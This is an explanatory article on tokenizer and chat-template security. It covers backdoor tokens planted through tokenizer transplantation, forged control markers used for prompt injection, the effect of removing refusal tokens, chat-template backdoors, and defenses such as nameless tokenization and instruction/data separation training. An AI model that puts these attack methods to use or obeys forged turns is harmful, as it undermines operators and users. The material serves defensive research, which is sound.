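Suppose the donor has a token for "bookshop" and the base does not, but both have "book" and "shop". The software first describes the donor's vector for "bookshop" as a weighted sum of the donor's vectors for shared tokens. With made-up weights, that might be:

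d(bookshop) ≈ 0.6 · d(book) + 0.5 · d(shop)

It then applies the same weights to the base's own vectors for those tokens:

b(bookshop) = 0.6 · b(book) + 0.5 · b(shop)

Only the weights, or coefficients, pass from one model to the other. The base model could not use the vectors themselves, since its own may have a different length. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) gave the method its standard form, in which the software picks a small number of shared tokens one at a time. Mergekit, a toolkit for combining models, uses this method by default.

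It isn't obvious that weights fitted in one model should mean anything in another. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on a family of Portuguese models, explains that the embedding spaces of different models are roughly aligned on the tokens they share. In the simplest case, one space is a rotated copy of the other. If R is the rotation and b(j) = R · d(j) for every shared token j, then any weighted sum carries over exactly:

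Σ β_j · b(j) = R · Σ β_j · d(j)

Real models only approximate this, and the quality of the new rows depends on how close the approximation is. The Tucano developers replaced the 151,000-token vocabulary of three Qwen3 models with a 49,000-token Portuguese one, which removed about 68% of the embedding parameters. Performance held up reasonably well on the harder benchmarks but got worse on easier ones that depend on fluent language modeling. These were pretrained models, not yet chat assistants, so the results don't show how the change affects refusals.

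### A token that is harmless until someone transplants it

Where the rotation fails, the same weights can produce an unremarkable vector in the donor and a very influential one in the base. Liu, Yu and colleagues showed in *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* (since retitled *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*) that an attacker can exploit this. The attacker adds one token, with its embedding, to a donor model and publishes the model, without changing the donor's layers, the transplant software or the base. The donor almost never writes the token, but the base model may write it constantly after a transplant.

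In a transplant, the weights used to combine existing rows can be negative or add up to more than one. A new token can therefore outscore every token whose row was used to build it, so the bound that holds for averaged rows doesn't protect the base model.

Liu and colleagues measured the share of replies that contained the token at least once, using 256 prompts from each of three sets (general instructions, reading questions and school mathematics). They tested 65 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the main results concern 20 pairs formed from five small models. In 10 of the 20, the token appeared in at least half of the base's replies on one or more prompt sets, while staying at or below 5% in the donor. With a 20% threshold for the base, the count rises to 13. The attack therefore failed or only partly worked in many pairs, but an attacker can check a pair in advance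 because both models are public. In one pair, by contrast, the base produced the token in every reply to the mathematics prompts and the donor never did.

A single donor, Gemma-2-2B, worked against many bases. Across 13 bases from five model families, the average rate was above 99% for eight and above 68% for ten, while the donor's own rate never exceeded 3%. Each base needed its own version of the added row, so an attacker would have to guess which base people will use, or plant several tokens and risk someone questioning their purpose.

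Liu and colleagues also report that the donor's benchmark scores stay the same, as expected when its layers are unchanged and the new token never comes up. One of their examples is weaker evidence than it seems, because the donor's unchanged score of 0.24 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, is close to the score of about 0.25 that guessing would produce.

What the planted token does to the base depends on the pair:

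| Base | Donor | Replies with the token | Share of all output | Coherence: original, clean transplant, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Qwen2-0.5B | 100% | 100% | 0.999, 0.778, 0.624 |
| Ministral-3B | Qwen2-0.5B | 66% | 9.4% | 0.948, 0.919, 0.956 |
| Ministral-3B | Gemma-2-9B | 97% | 23.5% | 0.948, 0.925, 0.832 |

The first model is useless because it only repeats the token. The other two still write readable answers, but with extra content chosen by the attacker. The paper's examples include an insult in the middle of a mathematical solution and a hidden tag that marks the model's output. The coherence scores also show that a non-malicious transplant can do real harm, as it did to SmolLM2.

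These harms are broken or unwanted output. The main experiments do not measure refusals, and there is no particular reason to expect a token that interrupts all output to make a model more likely to help with a crime. The token might disrupt a refusal, but the model would still have to generate the dangerous content.

This is a backdoor by the earlier definition, because someone planted it and it stays hidden until triggered. Its odd trigger is a developer's decision to transplant the tokenizer, rather than a phrase or a date. Even thorough testing of the donor won't reveal it. Filters that look for embeddings with unusual statistics also missed it, so the useful checks are those the developer runs after the transplant.

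Later steps that a developer might take did not reliably remove it either. Merging the affected base model with a clean one, which combines their weights, left the planted direction intact. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two affected models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. This suppressed the token mainly on prompts that resembled the training data. The token still appeared in more than 87% of outputs when the prompts were passages of encyclopedia text to continue. Models fine-tuned only on mathematics still produced it in more than 70% of outputs, on average, for other kinds of prompt.

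This shows that light fine-tuning is a poor defense, but it doesn't show that the token would survive every kind of training. Liu and colleagues suggest retraining the embeddings but did not test this. Ordinary vocabulary expansion includes this step, so a developer who transplants a tokenizer and then trains the new embedding rows on a few hundred million tokens may well be safer than one who uses the result without further training.

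### What happens to text when a token is removed

People remove tokens to save memory or to keep a model from using a particular language. In *How do I remove tokens from a BPE Tokenizer's vocabulary?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user wanted to remove certain Chinese tokens from Qwen2's tokenizer. Deleting only the vocabulary entries made the tokenizer return unknown tokens, presumably because the remaining merge rules still joined pieces into tokens that no longer had an entry. The user had to remove the matching merge rules as well.

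Once a token and its rule are both removed, the tokenizer splits the text into smaller pieces. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, deleting "ug" and its rule turns "bug" from two tokens into three single-letter tokens. It also affects "hug", because the rule for "hug" joins "h" to "ug", which no longer exists. The entry for "hug" remains in the table, but the tokenizer can't produce it. One deletion can make many longer tokens unusable in this way.

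Removing the token for a slur or a poison doesn't stop a model with a byte-level tokenizer from reading or writing the word, because the tokenizer can still encode it as single bytes. The model may handle the word less well, since it seldom saw it split up this way in training. Splitting the word may also weaken a refusal that depended on recognizing it.

A developer who removes a token also has to deal with its row in the embedding matrix. If the row stays, the network can still produce an identifier that has no text. If the developer deletes the row, every later row moves up by one, and the tokenizer must renumber the later tokens to match. Otherwise, thousands of tokens will point to the wrong rows, which is the kind of remapping described in the previous section.

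### Longer sequences and lost instructions

Verma and Zhang, who also showed how an altered normalizer can affect a shopping chatbot, changed how the tokenizers of five small models merge text, without changing the models' weights. They encoded the same sentences before and after, and report about 2.09 times as many tokens per character after the change, with individual models ranging from 2.00 to 2.28 times. All five started at 0.321 tokens per character, as one would expect of models that took their tokenizer from GPT-2, so this is closer to one test repeated than to five independent tests.

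A model can attend to only a limited number of tokens at once, its context window. At GPT-2's rates, a window of 4,000 tokens would hold about 12,500 characters of English before the change and 5,900 after it. For other languages the picture is mixed:

| Language | Tokens per character before | After | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.321 | 0.681 | 112% |
| Chinese | 0.460 | 0.984 | 114% |
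| Hindi | 0.875 | 1.531 | 75% |

According to the article, Chinese and Hindi had larger percentage increases than English, but its numbers don't support this for Hindi. Hindi is still worst off, with room for only about 2,600 characters.

Verma and Zhang conclude that prompts, history and system instructions are all truncated, and that safety rules are among the first to be affected. They tested neither truncation nor safety, so this is an inference, and it holds only under certain conditions.

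The first condition is that the context window overflows. A 2,000-character set of safety rules would grow from about 640 tokens to about 1,360, which is about a third of a 4,000-token window but a trivial part of the windows of 100,000 tokens or more that many current models have. Overflow is most likely in long conversations, in agents that read large documents, and in small models on cheap hardware.

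The second condition is how the software handles a sequence that is too long. The rules stay in place if the software rejects the request, though the service then fails, or if it drops the oldest exchanges but keeps the system message. If it cuts tokens from the front of the sequence, where the system message usually sits, it removes the rules. If it cuts from the end, it removes the user's latest question instead.

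Even in the bad case, the model loses only the rules in the prompt. It keeps the refusals it learned in safety training, because those are in its weights and don't take up any of the context window. An operator who relies on written instructions ("never discuss another customer's account") therefore faces more risk than one who relies on the model's general reluctance to help with crimes. The operator would probably also notice the change from the bill, since a service that charges by the token would cost about twice as much to use.

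### Tokens that someone added for safety

Some tokens are added to make a model safer, so removing them can make it less safe. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on examples in which every refusal began with a special refusal token and every ordinary answer began with a response token. The model learned to begin its output with one of the two. An operator can then have the software start a refusal whenever the refusal token's probability is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model more cautious without retraining.

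| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe requests refused | Acceptable requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversations | 55.2% | 1.3% |
| Plus refusals and borderline examples | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| Plus the refusal and response tokens | 99.5% | 13.3% |

Nearly all of the gain on unsafe requests came from the training examples. The tokens mostly reduced needless refusals and let the operator adjust how often the model refuses. Removing the tokens from a model trained with them could lower its performance by more than 0.3 points, because the model has learned to make its decision through them.

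This happens because the softmax makes the probabilities of the remaining tokens sum to 1. Suppose the model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.90, the response token 0.08 and everything else 0.02. If the refusal token is removed, the remaining probabilities are each divided by 0.10, and the response token rises to 0.80. A model that was about to refuse now most likely begins with the token that introduces an answer. If both tokens are removed, the model starts directly on the text, and its behavior is unpredictable.

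Jain and colleagues tested a close equivalent of deleting a refusal token from the vocabulary. They trained a version of the model with five refusal tokens, each for a different kind of request, and blocked them one at a time. Blocking a token reduced refusals of that kind of request and mostly left the others unchanged. The exception was requests that treat the model as a person, which often overlapped with other categories and led the model to produce a different refusal token instead.

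The refusal and response tokens predict the model's behavior well, but not perfectly. In normal use, 1,019 of the 1,048 replies that began with the refusal token were refusals, as were 46 of the 323 that began with the response token. The model would therefore probably still refuse some requests if the refusal token were removed, but nobody has measured how often.

A later user could accidentally remove these tokens, for example by replacing the vocabulary with one that lacks them. Further fine-tuning on conversations without the tokens could also make the model less likely to produce them.

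*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes a defense that depends entirely on added tokens. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The defense adds about five tokens and trains only their embeddings to make the model ignore such instructions. By contrast, the embeddings of new tokens are usually the only part of a model that safety training hasn't changed. An application developer puts the defensive tokens in front of the input when security matters and leaves them out when it doesn't.

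Leaving out the defensive tokens restores exactly the undefended model, because the rest of the model is unchanged. This lets a developer choose whether to use the defense, but routine maintenance can also remove it. For example, reinstalling a fresh copy of the original tokenizer would undo the tampering described in the previous section. But if the application writes the defensive tokens as text, that tokenizer would no longer recognize them and would split them into ordinary fragments.

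## Control tokens and chat templates

Control tokens are meant to indicate the source of each part of a chat model's input. An operator's rule works only if the model attributes it to the operator and doesn't treat a sentence on a web page as a newer rule.

### How a model learns who is speaking

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists three traditional roles in chat templates: system, user and assistant. Agents also need a role for tool results, and reasoning models have markers around their reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that roles carry different levels of authority. System messages take priority over user messages, and the model should treat tool results as information, never as instructions.

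A control token has no such meaning when a developer first adds it to the vocabulary. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, compared three pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained to hold conversations. Each prompt contained a planted instruction behind a forged marker. The marker reached the model either as a control token or as several ordinary tokens that spell the same text. The table shows how much the control token raised the score of the tool the attacker wanted, relative to the tool the user's task called for:

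| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

These are scores before the softmax, so 7.82 multiplies the odds of the attacker's tool by about 2,500, while 0.33 multiplies them by only about 1.4. The effect varies widely in size but has the same direction in all three pairs. Zhan and colleagues suggest this happens because control tokens appear in chat training only at genuine boundaries, so the model can learn that their embeddings signal a new turn containing instructions.

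Models also use cues other than control tokens to tell roles apart. Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to detect which role's markers surrounded a passage. They used the same web text for every role, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. On average, the probes gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were none, and 85% when the markers labeled the whole conversation as the user's. The genuine markers had almost no influence here, and the result seems to have depended on the style of the text.

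### One marker, two encodings

In Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the marker that opens the assistant's turn has the identifier 32001. The same characters can be encoded as six ordinary tokens, as Willison showed in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (2024). Both encodings decode to the same text, but only 32001 is a control token. Ideally, the template would produce the control token, and the same characters typed by a user would be encoded as ordinary tokens.

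By default, tokenizers produce a control token whether its text comes from the template or from a message. They search for added tokens before splitting the text, and the same function usually encodes the template and the messages together. Willison passed on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the problem to SQL injection, in which a database runs a user's text as a command. Carlini, a security researcher, described an early case in which the text of an end-of-document token confused a chatbot. He guessed that the chat software stopped only at a different token, while the underlying model still recognized this one.

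The control markers of open models are public, so an attacker can forge a control token by writing its marker in text that the model will read. Some hosted services reject messages that contain these markers, so the problem mainly affects people who run open models themselves.

### The audit of 256 tokenizers

In September 2026, Yang, Jang and Lim measured how common the problem is (*Nameless Tokenization*, 2026). They took the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public model hub and excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizer would not load without running the repository's own code. For each of the remaining 256, they rendered sample conversations to find which control tokens the template actually uses, then put the text of those tokens in a user's message.

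All 256 tokenizers turned some of that text into a control token. All but one also did so when the text went through the library function that applies the chat template. In 2024, Willison had called that function the better option but wanted confirmation that it handled the problem.

The usual remedy is the setting `split_special_tokens`, which makes the tokenizer break the text of special tokens into ordinary pieces. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* lists it as off by default. Even with the setting on, a message could still produce a control token in 56.6% of the tokenizers. The rate was 84.7% among 59 tokenizers from the Qwen family, 72.2% among 18 from DeepSeek, and zero among the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

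Zhan and colleagues surveyed 400 popular chat models and found a similar gap in 255 of them, or 64%. When they grouped models whose tokenizers behave identically, 33 of the 67 distinct configurations were affected. Because many repositories copy a popular tokenizer, the count by configuration is a better measure of how often developers make this choice, while the count by model is a better measure of how much deployed software is exposed.

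### Why tool and reasoning markers escape the setting

The setting affects only tokens that the tokenizer's files declare special. Yang and colleagues found that 56.2% of the repositories lack that label on at least one control token. The label is most often missing from the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. The tokenizer still recognizes these as whole tokens, and it gives no error when the setting skips them.

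Neither study explains why developers leave the label off, but one plausible reason is that Hugging Face's library can also remove special tokens when it decodes a model's output. Agent software needs the tool-call markers in the output to determine which tool to run, so labeling them special could break tool calling. The same label controls both what the library removes from output and what it splits in input, and a developer might want different settings for the two.

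This gap matters because agents read web pages, emails and other text written by outsiders through tool results. Zhan and colleagues tested forgeries made only of the unlabeled tool markers on four models. Encoding the markers as control tokens rather than ordinary tokens raised the attack's success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points. Forged system turns succeeded 18 to 51 points more often than these forgeries.

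### Removing the path from messages to control tokens

Yang and colleagues propose a defense called nameless tokenization, which encodes messages and templates separately. The software encodes messages with a copy of the tokenizer whose table of added tokens is empty. This copy has the same vocabulary and merge rules as the original, but nothing in it maps text to a control token. To encode the template, the software renders the conversation with placeholders instead of messages, finds the markers that come from the template, and inserts their identifiers directly.

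Write C for the set of control identifiers and f_c for the encoder that handles messages. The defense is meant to guarantee that

f_c(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

The guarantee doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous strings in advance. Yang and colleagues also tried 16,415 altered spellings of the markers. Of these, 27.3% produced a control token without a defense, 5.1% did with the split_special_tokens setting on, and none did under nameless tokenization.

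The guarantee holds only if the table is the only way to produce the control identifiers. Zhan and colleagues, who built a very similar encoder, found an exception in Kimi-K2, an open model whose ordinary vocabulary includes five tool markers. They had to add a rule that excludes those five identifiers when the encoder chooses how to split the text.

Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes an earlier use of this idea. After its first tokenizer, the company adopted markers that exist only as identifiers, so that users could not type them. Packaging a tokenizer can evidently remove this property, because in Yang and colleagues' experiments the tokenizer of Mistral's Ministral-3-8B turned typed markers into control tokens.

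Nameless tokenization barely affects ordinary use. On prompts without an attack, it produced the same tokens as the standard tokenizer. Average accuracy on three simple tasks was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for the standard tokenizer, a difference that Yang and colleagues attribute to noise in one model.

The defense also helps when a message legitimately contains markers, as a log from chat software might. Yang and colleagues wrote 200 questions that asked models to copy such text, name its first marker, count the markers or redact them. Accuracy rose from 8.5% with the standard tokenizer to 59.9% with nameless tokenization. The standard tokenizer scores low partly because a model that copies a marker exactly must write a control token, which ends its turn. Filters that alter the message also scored lower than nameless tokenization overall. Accuracy was 2.2% when the filter deleted the markers,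 23.0% when it replaced them with a placeholder and 24.1% when it replaced them with look-alike characters. The two replacement filters were slightly better than nameless tokenization at redaction, though. The test texts are synthetic, so these figures measure how much filters damage such text, not how often people need to process it.

### How much a forged marker adds

Keeping control tokens out of messages does not necessarily stop attacks. To measure the effect on attacks, Yang and colleagues planted the same instruction in 296 task prompts and varied only the text in front of it. The instruction told the model to reply with a fixed, harmless string, so the results show whether a model obeys a planted instruction, not whether it would do something dangerous. The system message described the task and gave no warning.

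| Text before the planted instruction | Success with standard tokenizer | Success with nameless tokenization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

For the forged user turn, the marker's resemblance to a boundary mattered most, adding 30.4 points (from 62.4% to 92.8%), while its identifier added only 7.1 (from 92.8% to 99.9%). Misspelled markers, which never become control tokens, worked as well as correctly spelled ones that the defense had turned into ordinary text.

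The 7.1-point average comes mostly from Ministral-3-8B, where the identifier added 32.8 points. It added 2 points or less in each of the other four models, which already obeyed at least 98% of the time when the markers were ordinary text and so had little room for an increase. With a second, differently worded planted instruction, the identifier slightly reduced obedience on average.

The drop from 33.1% to 7.4% for forged tool results needs even more care, because only two of the five templates have a tool role. Qwen-3.8-27B's rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%, while Ministral-3-8B hardly ever obeyed the forged results to begin with, so the overall drop comes almost entirely from Qwen.

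Under the defense, the success rate of forged system turns rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. The largest increase was in Llama-3.1-8B, from 25.7% to 90.9%, while the rate for Qwen-3.8-27B fell from 100% to 71.3%. Yang and colleagues point out that without its control tokens the forgery no longer closes the user's turn, so the planted instruction stays inside the message the model is answering. A model may well be more likely to act on a request there than on one in an odd second system message. The three filters also raised the success rate, to between 59.7% and 64.5%, so the problem isn't limited to nameless tokenization.

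### A system message that warns the model

One extra sentence in the system message changes the picture considerably. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment after telling the models to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it:

| Model | No marker | Forged user turn, standard | Forged user turn, nameless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
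| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

In Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly all plain instructions but hardly any forged turns. This makes sense if the model treats the user's message as finished, because the warning then no longer covers what follows. Averaged over the five models, the identifier now accounted for about 27 points and the marker's appearance for about 10, roughly the reverse of the earlier result. Nameless tokenization reduced the success rate of forged tool results in Qwen-3.8-27B from 53.4% to 0.7%. Deleting the markers worked about as well against forged user turns, so the advantage of nameless tokenization there is mainly that it leaves the message intact.

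The identifier mattered even more in Zhan and colleagues' experiments with agents. Each agent read a tool result containing a forged system turn, and the attack succeeded if the agent called the attacker's tool. Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 points in Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. Adding the same number of tokens elsewhere in the text had almost no effect, so longer prompts don't explain the drop.

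Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, and the value of the identifier ranges widely:

| Experiment | Value of the identifier in Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues, no warning | 0.3 points |
| Yang and colleagues, with warning | 48.3 points |
| Zhan and colleagues, harmful tool calls | 58.2 points |

The most likely explanation is that a control token matters when the model would otherwise resist. A bare task prompt gives the model little reason to resist, since Llama obeyed 63.5% of plain instructions without any marker. Zhan and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier study by Deng and colleagues, which found no effect in Qwen3-8B. In that study, the model was already almost certain to call the attacker's tool, so the probability of a call could hardly rise.

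Qwen3-8B may also help reconcile these results with Ye and colleagues' finding about style. Adding the identifier raised attack success by only 8 points when the model reasoned before acting, but by 50 when reasoning was off. Most of the change came from attacks without control tokens, whose success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. The model can apparently infer from the text that a new turn has begun, but it often needs to reason to do so, whereas a control token has that effect immediately.

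The differences are smaller in full agent tasks. On a benchmark that counts an attack only if it achieves its goal after several steps, the identifier made a difference of 10.3 points in Qwen3-8B and 6.8 in Qwen3-32B. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker who adapts to the defense can regain most of the lost attack success without using any control tokens.

### Training models to separate instructions from data

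Tokenizer defenses don't change the model's weights, so an instruction in plain language works as well as before. Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions that appear in the data. *StruQ* (2024) did both. It used reserved tokens to separate the prompt from the data, removed any copies of those tokens from the data, and trained the model on examples with instructions in both parts, where the correct answer followed only the prompt.

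Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further at IBM in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*. They assigned six unused vocabulary entries to new delimiters, a harmless remapping that avoids enlarging the embedding matrix. Every instruction and piece of data gets a label, and a separate block names the instruction to carry out. The model learns to follow only that instruction, no matter how many commands a document contains.

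They trained two Granite models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 4.6 billion tokens in this format and compared them with versions trained on ordinary chat templates. When the attack was in the text of a language task, its success rate fell from 100% to 0.1% in the smaller model and from 96.3% to 0.02% in the larger one. When it was in a tool result, the rate fell from 99.2% to 5.6% in the smaller model and from 52.8% to 3.1% in the larger one. An earlier paper on the format, *LLMON* (2026), found that training on ordinary chat templates did little to improve performance on prompts with distracting instructions and often worsened it. This suggests that the gains don't come from extra training alone. It is unclear how much the reserved delimiters contributed and how much came from 130,000 training examples with planted instructions.

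Average scores on a set of safety tests also rose, from 80.9 to 89.6 in the smaller model and from 84.2 to 90.4 in the larger one. The drawbacks were modest. Prompts became 7 to 15% longer, and the larger model lost about 4.5 points in mathematics.

IBM's security team then attacked the models with a wider range of methods. The trained models resisted 80 to 85% of attacks hidden in data, but only 33 to 37% of those in the user's message. Separating instructions from data can't do much about a harmful request from the user, because that request really is an instruction. Models have to learn to refuse it through ordinary safety training. Shbita and colleagues also stress that the separation is learned, so it isn't guaranteed to hold.

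Yang and colleagues tested how their defense combines with this kind of training, using three released versions of one model. The first had no separation training. The second, ISE, adds a signal to each token's embedding that marks the kind of text it belongs to. The third, ASIDE, represents instructions and data with different embeddings. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the standard tokenizer and the second is for nameless tokenization.

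| Training | Accuracy without attack | Forged user turn | Forged system turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.1% | 61.1%, 60.8% | 98.0%, 66.6% |
| ISE | 85.1% | 26.0%, 2.0% | 20.6%, 63.2% |
| ASIDE | 74.7% | 0.0%, 0.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped nearly all attacks, so adding nameless tokenization gave no further protection, but ASIDE lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. With ISE, nameless tokenization nearly eliminated successful forged user turns but made forged system turns succeed three times as often. An operator who combines nameless tokenization with either method therefore can't assume that the combination is safer, and would have to test it.

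### Backdoors in the template itself

An altered chat template can be a backdoor. Wang and colleagues showed in *BadTemplate* that instructions hidden in a template can make a model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears, without any change to its weights. The forgeries described above are not backdoors, because nobody has planted anything in the model or its files.

Such an attack meets all three tests. Someone plants the instructions, a trigger activates them, and the model otherwise behaves normally. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* reports no measurable loss of performance in eighteen models on inputs without the trigger. Hugging Face's automated scans also missed the altered files. People who only test the model won't see the instructions, but someone who reads the template can find them.

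## Under-trained and glitch tokens

A control token affects a model because the model learned the token's meaning in training. Large vocabularies also contain tokens that rarely appeared in the training data. A model that receives one of these may misread the text, produce nonsense or answer a different question, even if nobody has altered any files.

### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported on LessWrong that some tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 caused very strange output. The most famous was "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* lists many follow-up posts. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) notes that the strange tokens were the ones closest to the mean of all embeddings, which is roughly where one would expect to find vectors that training had hardly changed.

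The tokenizer and the model learn from different data, so a username can be common in the tokenizer's training text but rare in the model's. The username then gets its own token, but the model has little chance to learn a meaningful embedding for it. *Nokens*, an early forum post, compares such an embedding to a random vector that the model hasn't learned to handle.

Whether a token is under-trained depends on the model as well as the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo confirmed SolidGoldMagikarp as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself. They suggest that the later models' training data differed more from the text used to train the tokenizer than GPT-2's did.

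### Four overlapping terms

Writers often use "glitch token" and "under-trained token" interchangeably, but one describes behavior and the other describes training history.

| Term | Meaning | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under-trained | The model seldom or never saw the token in training | Training data, or signs in the embeddings |
| Untrained | The model never saw it | Training data, or other clear evidence |
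| Unreachable | The tokenizer never produces it from text | Decode the token, encode the result, compare identifiers |
| Glitch | The model behaves erratically when it receives the token | Test the model |

A token can belong to one group and not the others. A reserved placeholder is untrained but harmless if it never appears in the input. An unreachable token may have been common in training if the tokenizer's behavior changed afterwards. A model can also mishandle a token that appeared many times in training.

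### Reading a token's history from its embedding

Developers rarely publish how often each token occurred in training, so Land and Bartolo (2024) look for under-trained tokens using two signs in the model's weights.

One is the direction of a token's row in the output matrix, E_out. At each training step, the update to row j is proportional to

−(p_j − y_j) · h

where p_j is the probability the model gave to token j, h is the network's final vector, and y_j is 1 if j was the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, y_j is always 0, so every step pushes its row a little further away from h. All unused tokens receive similar pushes and end up pointing in a similar direction.

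To find that direction, the method averages the rows of a set R of tokens that are known to be unused, such as placeholders:

u = (1/|R|) · Σ_{r∈R} E_out[r]

It then calculates each token's cosine distance from this average:

d_j = 1 − (E_out[j] · u) / (‖E_out[j]‖ ‖u‖)

The distance is 0 for a row that points the same way as u and 1 for a row at right angles to it. Tokens with small distances are suspected of being under-trained.

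The other sign is a short row, measured by its norm, for the token in the input matrix, E_in. If the model has separate input and output matrices, an input row gets a learning signal only in steps where its token appears. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If decay removes one part in 100,000 per step, an unused row keeps less than 1% of its length after 500,000 steps. This sign works without a list of known unused tokens, but it fails if embeddings are exempt from decay, as they were in the first OLMo model. For models with tied embeddings, Land and Bartolo rely on cosine distance.

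Neither sign has a natural cutoff, so the method tests the most suspicious 2% of tokens. It gives the model repetitive prompts in which a normal token would be a very likely continuation. A token is confirmed as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in all of them.

The best check on the method came from OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data is public. Both signs correlated with how often each token appeared in that data, for common tokens as well as rare ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens and found 191 failures. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens, about 2% of the total, found over 90% of those failures (175 according to the paper's text, 178 according to its results table).

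The repetition test can wrongly fail a token that the model handles correctly but tends to translate into English instead of repeating. Because its threshold is strict, the test also misses some tokens that cause trouble in ordinary prompts.

### Why some models have hundreds and others a handful

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, but the numbers differed enormously:

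| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

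GPT-NeoX and OLMo are the most useful models to compare because they share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX's developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, while OLMo's developers reused the tokenizer but trained their model on different data. Qwen's developers also reused a tokenizer, extending one of OpenAI's to more than 150,000 entries, including archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that never occur in normal text.

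The figure for Qwen1.5 32B is probably an undercount. The test covered only the top 2% of suspect tokens, and 83% of those failed, so many further down the ranking would probably have failed too.

A large vocabulary can contain more junk tokens, but it doesn't have to produce many failures, as Command R+ shows. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary but very different numbers of failures, so the training run matters too. A larger model trained on more text has more chances to learn a rare token.

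StarCoder2's tokenizer data is public, and Land and Bartolo traced several of its long under-trained tokens to a single document that repeated a string of placeholder Latin to illustrate long variable names. Byte-pair encoding chooses merges by counting occurrences, so one repetitive file can add tokens to the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can contribute to a merge. Other under-trained tokens came from processing errors. For example, Yi's vocabulary contains "nConsequently", probably because software mishandled the line break before the word.

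Tokenizer design can also reduce the problem. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers that share the first 90% of their vocabulary. One fills the rest with more word fragments, the other with multi-word phrases. The paper trains a small Llama model with each and finds far fewer under-trained tokens with the tokenizer that includes phrases.

### Newer tests and newer models

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Llama 2 chat model that replied "hello world" when asked to repeat the string "Mediabestanden". Instead of relying on embeddings, its method looks for tokens that make the model's next-token prediction especially uncertain. It then tests each candidate with three differently worded requests to repeat it, and counts it as a glitch token only if the model's most likely next token is wrong every time. This guards against failures caused by the wording of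 one prompt. The test is more lenient than Land and Bartolo's threshold in one respect, because a token can count as a glitch even if the model gives it a probability well above 1%, as long as another token ranks higher.

Among the first 2,000 tokens it checked in each of ten models, GlitchMiner found an average of 980 glitch tokens, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method. Three models account for about four-fifths of the difference. In Llama 2 7B, GlitchMiner found 532 glitch tokens and the older method found 186, but in Qwen2.5 7B GlitchMiner found slightly fewer than the older method. The older method therefore still works well on many models, and it takes very little compute.

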